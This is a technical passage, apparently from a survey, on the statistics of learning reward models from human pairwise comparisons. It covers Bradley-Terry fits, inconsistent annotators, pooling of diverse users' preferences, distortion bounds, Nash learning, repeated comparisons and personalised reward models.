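The last two rows differ because the constants cancel when two models answer the same prompts. Differences in scale can still reverse which model appears better. Suppose model A's answer is better by 2 on one prompt and model B's is better by 1 on another, so A leads by 0.5 on average. If imprecise annotators on the first prompt make that gap look like 0.8, B appears to lead by 0.1.

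The most tempting misuse of reward scores is to apply one threshold everywhere, even though the same score can mean different things in different contexts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score cannot be read as a probability. It recommends a separate calibration step before using scores to block unsafe answers or choose which model handles a request. Calibration needs information that comparisons lack, such as labels marking individual answers as acceptable or not.

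*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses such labels in training. Its reward model gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The predicted probability of choosing the first of two responses is the probability that its rating is higher. Extra labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie parts of the rating scale to levels of quality, like the anchors described earlier. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points across four model sizes. But these benchmarks test whether a model ranks answers correctly, not whether a threshold works across prompts.

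### When the right order is enough

The first row of the table has the weakest requirement. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton argue that many developers need only *order consistency*, which means that the fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as the true one. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this requirement, even if it predicts choice probabilities inaccurately.

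This allows a simpler method, in which the developer labels each response as a winner or a loser and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, rather than modelling the difference between two rewards. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. When each response is compared only with others to the same prompt, the score estimates how often it beats them, so scores still can't be used to compare responses to different prompts.

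Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They took the "true" rewards from existing reward models and simulated annotators who made mistakes in 5% to 38% of comparisons. For each test prompt, they used the fitted reward to select the highest-scoring of 500 responses. The classifiers generally led to better selections and were less affected by labeling errors, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

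These results support using the classifier to pick the best response, where only the order of the rewards matters. They don't show that it would work for KL-penalised training, which the researchers left out because it would have required training a new language model for every run. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but gets the differences between their rewards wrong can still push a language model too far on some prompts and not far enough on others.

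Sun and colleagues also had their simulated annotators compare answers to different prompts. These comparisons could identify the missing differences between the prompts' constants, and they improved the fitted rewards considerably, especially when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. In one of the paper's examples, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of the rewards raises this to 78%. Comparing across prompts also makes the labels more accurate, because the gaps between rewards tend to be larger. However, the simulated annotator was a reward model, which can score any answer, while people may not have a stable view on whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

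### Do annotators have stable preferences?

Even for a single prompt, an annotator may have no settled view to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should establish whether labels express preferences before working out how to combine them. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot, so the wording of a question can change the answer.

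Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two datasets in which people gave ratings out of 100. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical text and classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real view, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because these cases were selected for being inconsistent, the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

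In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The last result shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators as well as thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

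It is also uncertain how far the findings carry over to binary choices. If someone uses the top of the scale one day and the middle the next, their ratings will look inconsistent even if they would always pick the same answer from a pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be more direct than answering an abstract question about preferences, and that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

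One reply is that random choice models already allow for people who change their minds. Someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. Purely random answers also do limited harm. If an annotator picks at random a fifth of the time, a true reward gap of 2 is estimated as 1.42. The better response still gets the higher reward, and a model that starts out equally likely to give either response and is trained with λ = 1 gives the better one 80% of the time instead of 88%. Random answers do more harm if they are more common on some subjects than others, because the scale of the rewards then varies between prompts.

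Annotators' habits are a bigger problem than random answers, because a default leaning towards some answers can hide even the order of the rewards, as described earlier. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* also covers a milder case, in which annotators' attention varies from pair to pair but they have no default leaning. Their choices then still show which response in each pair has the higher reward, but not by how much.

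Repeating a small share of the comparisons with the two answers swapped would help detect random answers and some habits. Someone who independently picks the better answer 88% of the time will choose the same answer both times in 79% of repeated comparisons. Someone who picks at random will do so half the time, and someone who always picks the answer on the left never will. The repeats need to be far enough apart that annotators don't simply remember their first choice. Repeats can't distinguish a person who has no opinion from one who has thought carefully and finds the answers equally good, but both produce log-odds of zero, so training treats them the same way.

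## From 2023: many users behind one set of answers

Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a single reward function. Even if each annotator has stable preferences that follow the logistic model exactly, the pooled fit can favour an answer that gives people less utility on average, and recruiting more annotators does not correct this.

### When the majority and the average disagree

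Suppose every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and a choice precision of 5. Answer A is better than answer B by 0.4 for 60% of users, and B is better than A by 1.0 for the other 40%. On average, B is better by

(0.4 × 1.0) - (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.16.

If each comparison comes from a randomly chosen user, A wins with probability

0.6 σ(5 × 0.4) + 0.4 σ(-5 × 1.0) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531.

A pooled logistic fit converts this into log-odds of 0.125, which puts A ahead by 0.025.

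The fit goes wrong because the average of users' choice probabilities differs from the logistic function of their average utility difference. A single user whose utility difference equalled the population's average would pick A with probability σ(-0.8), or 31%. The logistic curve flattens as differences grow, so a strong preference affects the choice probability little more than a moderate one does. If the minority preferred B by only 0.5, they would pick it 92% of the time instead of 99%, and A's share would rise from 53% to 56%, but the average difference would move from 0.16 in B's favour to 0.04 in A's.

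Less precise users would give a better pooled result, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. With β = 1, A wins only 46.7% of comparisons and the fit correctly ranks B first. When β reaches about 3.8, the fit ranks A first instead. Annotators who share a reward function but differ in reliability also distort a pooled fit, although they agree on which answer is better.

"Average utility" is meaningful only if different people's utilities have a common unit. The results below obtain that unit by assuming that everyone has the same β. If precision varies between people, a gap of 1.0 in one user's fitted utilities may represent a weaker preference than a gap of 0.4 in another's, as with the commuters Ana and Ben. For someone who rejects such comparisons between people, there is no average utility to recover, and they could reasonably accept the majority's choice of A.

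### What a pooled fit ranks by

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. The paper proves that if every pair appears equally often in the data, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate against the others. This average is called the *Borda count*, after a voting rule.

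The result follows from the estimating equation that Zermelo solved, in which each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the fitted utilities satisfy

Σ_j σ(u_i - u_j) = 1/2 + the sum of i's win rates.

The sum on the left includes option i itself, which contributes σ(0) = 1/2. If we replace u_i with a variable t, the left side becomes the same increasing function of t for every option, so an option with a higher total win rate always has a higher fitted utility.

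Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this order matches the order of average utilities if individual deviations from the average are independent between options and have the same well-behaved distribution for each. The condition fails when some options divide people more than others. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

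Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a starker example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. One answer has a reward of 1 for 90% of users and -10 for the other 10%, who find it offensive. The alternative has a reward of 0.5 for everyone. The first answer has the lower average reward, -0.1, but wins 56% of comparisons. If the offended users' reward for the first answer fell from -10 to -1,000, its share of wins would change by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

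A win rate also depends on the opponents. In another of their examples, two equally common types of user give three responses these rewards:

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average. If the third makes up 2% of the responses in the data and the other two are equally common, a pooled fit ranks the second above the first. At 4%, the order reverses, even with unlimited data. Direct preference optimisation also depends on how common each response is. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of opponents could alter the Borda ranking of the possible answers for 306 questions, including 136 where the top answer changed.

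Hidden context can also be the criterion for choosing, even if the same person makes every choice. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset, annotators picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a refusal on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a language model's safeguards.

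| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of rewards | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, ranked by a very low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a model that gives each answer a probability distribution over reward levels, so it can represent disagreement between the labels. The distribution alone made the model more vulnerable. Ranking answers by the 1% quantile of that distribution produced the improvement, because it penalises answers that are good by one criterion and terrible by the other. This ranking suits safety, but would also let a small, easily offended group veto harmless answers.

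### Average utility cannot be learned from anonymous pairs

No method of analysing the pooled data would solve the problem. If each record is one pick by a random, unidentified user, the population in the first example produces the same data as one in which every user prefers A by 0.025. In both, the picks are independent and each has a 53.1% chance of being A. Any rule for choosing the better answer therefore has the same chance of selecting B in both cases. B is the better answer only for the first population, so no rule can be right more than half the time in both. The proof extends to lists of any length by adding options that every user values exactly as much as A.

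Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for users who never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues credit Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with extending it to logistic choices. Shirali and colleagues' own proof covers any continuous link function and rules out even a weak guarantee. If we make 90% of any population indifferent between all the answers and multiply the remaining users' utilities by ten, the average utilities stay the same. In the first example, A's share of wins falls to 51%, and with 99% indifferent and utilities a hundred times as large, it falls to 50.1%. Swapping the names of the two answers gives a population with the opposite averages and a share of 49.9%. By making more users indifferent and scaling up the others' utilities to match, we can make the two records as hard to tell apart as we like. No fixed number of comparisons can therefore guarantee doing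 better than guessing for every population.

The second proof works only if utilities have no upper limit. If they lie between 0 and 1, the ambiguity remains, but the harm it can cause is bounded.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this damage by *distortion*, a term from voting theory. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method chooses, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility that was possible.

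Their lower bound comes from a population in which all the comparisons look like coin flips. With β = 5, let 2.5% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 97.5% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. Each answer then wins half of its comparisons, to within rounding. If each user supplies only one comparison, nothing in the data singles out the special answer, and on a long list any method is very unlikely to pick it. Yet its average utility is about 2.5 times that of the others. As the majority's small utility shrinks towards zero, with the minority shrinking to keep the balance, the ratio approaches

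(β/2) × (1 + e^(-β)) / (1 - e^(-β)).

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, never does worse than this in the limit of unlimited data. Without fitting a reward function, it searches for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other allowed policy. Such a policy always exists if policies can choose among answers at random, because comparing two policies is a symmetric game in which neither side has an advantage.

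The proof uses two straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u - v)) - 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u - (σ(β) - 1/2)v.

When u is at least v, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4. When u is smaller, the curve lies below the line joining its values at differences of -1 and 0, which has slope σ(β) - 1/2. The second slope is never larger than the first, so the inequality holds in both cases. Let u be a user's utility for an answer from the Nash policy and v their utility for an answer from the best policy. Averaged over users and answers, the left side can't be negative, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. So the best policy's average utility is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) - 1/2) times that of the Nash policy, which is the lower bound rearranged.

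The next table compares this with the worst case for a pooled reward model when there is no KL penalty or limit. Gölz and colleagues give only a range for that worst case.

| β | Nash learning | Pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.11 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.0 to 25.0 |

A limit on KL divergence makes the pooled method's worst case much worse, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone gives answers A, B and C utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1, but 1 user in 5,000 gives them 0, 1 and 0. A and B both almost always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of the minority. If almost every comparison involves C, the pooled fit ranks B above A, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high. If the starting model also almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps C rare, so training can only shift probability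 from A to B. This loss can grow exponentially with β.

The example relies on most comparisons involving an answer the model hardly ever gives. This mismatch disappears when developers compare answers sampled from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the pooled method can perform in that case. They also point out that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, have the same weakness.

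Nash learning does not fix the original example either. With only two answers, it picks the one that wins more than half the time, which is A. Its advantage is a better worst-case guarantee. The size of the loss, measured as the ratio of B's average utility to A's, depends on a zero point that we cannot infer from comparisons. If the majority's utilities for A and B are 0.4 and 0 and the minority's are 0 and 1, the ratio is 0.40/0.24, or 1.67. Adding 0.6 to both of the majority's utilities changes no choice, but the ratio falls to 0.76/0.60, or 1.27.

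### Rankings of three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the different types of user when there are many users but each supplies little data. Rankings of three or more responses can identify these types, even if the rankings are incomplete.

Suppose half of the users have a utility function u and the other half have the opposite one, -u. For two options that differ by d under u, the two halves pick the first with probabilities σ(βd) and σ(-βd), which average 1/2. This holds for every pair, however long the list of options, so pairwise choice rates cannot distinguish this population from one in which every user is indifferent among all the options.

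Rankings distinguish the two populations. Let half the users have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and the other half have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1. Each user ranks the options by choosing a favourite with Luce's formula and then choosing between the remaining two.

| Observation | Two opposite types | Indifferent users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wins in every pair | 50% | 50% |
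| B ranked first | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| B ranked second | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| B ranked last | 24.5% | 33.3% |

A ranking links several judgments by the same person. If people in a population who put A above B also tend to put B above C, the developer can see that connection without knowing who they are. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* reports a related proof that, in Thurstone's type of model, two-way comparisons give no information about correlations between the utilities of different options, but three-way rankings by large numbers of people do. Even rankings cannot reveal a shift that raises all of a person's utilities equally.

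Rankings of three responses are not always enough to identify the types of user. Three responses can be ranked in six orders, which gives five free proportions. Three types of user have two utility differences each and two population shares, which makes eight unknowns. As with Thurstone's count, a developer with more unknowns than proportions needs more sets of responses, or features that connect the utilities of different responses. The ranking model also has to be right. If people choose their favourite carefully and order the rest carelessly, a developer whose model assumes equal care may infer types that don't exist.

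To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between estimating each annotator's probable type and training a separate policy for each type. They then combine the policies into one that limits the largest regret of any type. Shirali and colleagues object that this procedure is complex and is not guaranteed to find the right types.

### How many repeats are enough?

The developer could also ask each user the same question several times. With enough repeats, the developer could estimate each user's choice probability, convert it to a utility difference and average these differences across users. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats this takes if there is no limit on the number of users. In their setting, users differ in what they value and in the tasks they bring, and the aim is to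 rank language models by average utility.

The obvious method needs surprisingly many repeats from each user. Suppose a user's true difference is 1, the largest allowed. The estimate from a few repeats can fall below 1, but the method cuts off anything above it, so the estimates are too low on average. With d repeats the bias is of order 1/√d, and averaging over more users doesn't remove it. Ranking two language models whose average utilities differ by Δ requires a bias smaller than Δ, so the method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats from each user on each task.

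A different way of scoring the repeats needs only about log(1/Δ). If p is the probability of picking the first option, its log-odds can be written as an infinite series:

log(p/(1 - p)) = Σ [p^k - (1 - p)^k]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Suppose the user picks the first option W times out of d. Let H_n be the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, with H_0 = 0, and give the user a score of

H_W - H_(d-W).

The average of this score is exactly the sum of the first d terms of the series. Because utilities are bounded, p can't be too close to 0 or 1, so the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than this logarithmic rate in the number of repeats it needs. Intuitively, d repeats reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, and two populations can match on all of these averages while their average utilities differ slightly.

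In the first example, the average score favours A with nine or fewer repeats. A's lead grows until the third repeat and then shrinks. With ten repeats, the average score is -0.02, which correctly ranks B above A. The true average log-odds are -0.8, so ten repeats get the order right but not the size of the difference. Because the score is so close to zero, the developer would also need many users to be sure of its sign.

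Aiyer and Shao further reduce the number of answers needed from each user by varying the number of repeats at random and giving extra weight to the rarer, later terms of the series. Most users then answer only a few times, and the average number of repeats stays constant however small the gap is. A few users must still answer about log(1/Δ) times. Even this is more than existing platforms collect. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three per user across all their questions.

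The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent and that the developer knows β. People who see a pair again may repeat their earlier choice from memory, as the Stanford students did. Ten remembered answers contain no more information than one, and scores fitted to them would make every preference look extreme.

Shirali and colleagues use panels instead of repeats. If one user of each type judges the same pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts, the log-odds of a unanimous vote for A are the sum of the users' individual log-odds. This holds because the probability of a unanimous vote is the product of the users' individual probabilities, so their odds multiply and their log-odds add. A panel of three majority users and two minority users from the first example has total log-odds of 3 × 2 - 2 × 5 = -4, so 98% of its unanimous verdicts correctly favour B. But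 the panel is unanimous only about once in 590 attempts. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that finds the best policy must ignore every split vote.

The researchers tried unanimous labels on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimisation. They resampled the simulated users' answers until the answers agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

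### Lasting disagreement, noise and indifference

A developer may have a simpler goal than recovering average utility, such as deciding what to do about a question on which annotators split evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that could produce the same 50:50 record:

- Everyone is torn and picks differently from one occasion to the next.
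- Half of the users always pick A and half always pick B.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form makes them choose, so they guess.

The first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for serving different answers to different people, and the third for asking a better question. Anonymous forced choices cannot show which one applies, no matter how many are collected.

To separate them, code a pick of A as 1 and a pick of B as -1, and let m be one user's average code over many occasions. The population average of m is μ, which the pooled data reveal. The variance of m between users is τ, the amount of *lasting disagreement*. If two independent picks have average codes m and m', they disagree with probability (1 - mm')/2. For two picks by the same user, averaging over users gives

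D_same = (1 - average of m²)/2.

Two different users' codes are independent, so for them

D_diff = (1 - μ²)/2.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

D_diff - D_same = (average of m² - μ²)/2 = τ/2.

The rate at which two different users disagree, minus the rate at which one user disagrees with their own earlier pick, is therefore exactly half the lasting disagreement, τ. This doesn't depend on a logistic curve. In the first example, the two rates are 49.8% and 13.1%, so τ is 0.73. If everyone instead had the same slight preference for A, both rates would be 49.8% and τ would be zero.

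Repeats can't separate the first population from the third, because an indifferent user who guesses produces the same data as a torn one. Letting users abstain identifies the third directly but can't distinguish the first from the second. A developer needs both kinds of data to separate all three, and Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting them on a small part of the dataset. In their simulations, only the combination recovers the right response in every case, but they generated the data from the theory's own model. They assume that indifferent users who have to choose pick each answer with equal probability. If these users tend to pick the left-hand answer or the longer one, even μ can't be estimated correctly from the forced choices.

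Instead of using richer data, Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, assumes that inconsistent choices come from a small number of preferences, each followed imperfectly. Under this assumption, looking for the explanation that needs few preferences and leaves few choices unexplained can recover the true number of preferences exactly. The method is less useful for a large population whose tastes vary continuously.

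### Models for individual users and groups

A developer who can serve different answers to different people may not need to average their preferences. But a new user might answer only a dozen questions, and fitting a separate weight for each of the 4,096 features in LLaMA 7B's last layer would usually take more than 8,000 comparisons from that user just to get finite estimates.

The solution is to learn most of the reward function from everyone and only a small part from each person. For user n, let

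u_n(y) = w_n·φ(y),

where the features φ(y) are the same for all users and the weights w_n are personal. If there are five features, perhaps measuring qualities such as length, warmth and caution, five suitably varied comparisons are enough to identify the user's weights from the choice probabilities. Finite estimates take more. Even picks made at random leave a 50% chance of separation after 10 comparisons and a 1% chance after 20, and consistent users need more. *The Missing Coefficients* uses a model of this kind.

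The approach depends on the shared features. To learn them, the developer needs records of which answers came from the same user, and the users' tastes must vary enough to reveal each feature. The features must also cover whatever each user cares about.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that people's preferences are also easy to combine when their utilities are weighted sums of the same features. The average utility is then a weighted sum of those features, and each weight is the average of the individual people's weights. The paper applies this to human judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and trolley problems. A developer could also count some people more than others in the average, or limit the harm to any one person.

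Choice precision matters when averaging weights across users. Suppose two users have opposite weights of 1 and -1 on warmth, and precisions of 2 and 1. Their true average is zero, but their fitted weights, which are multiplied by precision, are 2 and -1. These average 0.5, so the more consistent user has more influence. This uneven influence does no harm when the developer serves each user separately, since each user's favourite answer stays the same.

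A service may know which groups a user belongs to without asking, for instance from account settings. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that learns a policy that depends on group membership and needs only one comparison per user. As the data grow, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even if the groups overlap. The number of users the method needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

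Groups help most when their members agree. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the policy is allowed to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the method can guarantee no more than Nash learning does.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison from each respondent's ratings and used other ratings to evaluate the results. In the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which means the group received roughly 93% rather than 78% of the utility of its best fixed policy. Every group they examined did better with the new method. A second test, with six answers to one question, gave similar results, but a language model had generated the ratings. Neither test used comparisons that people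 had made.
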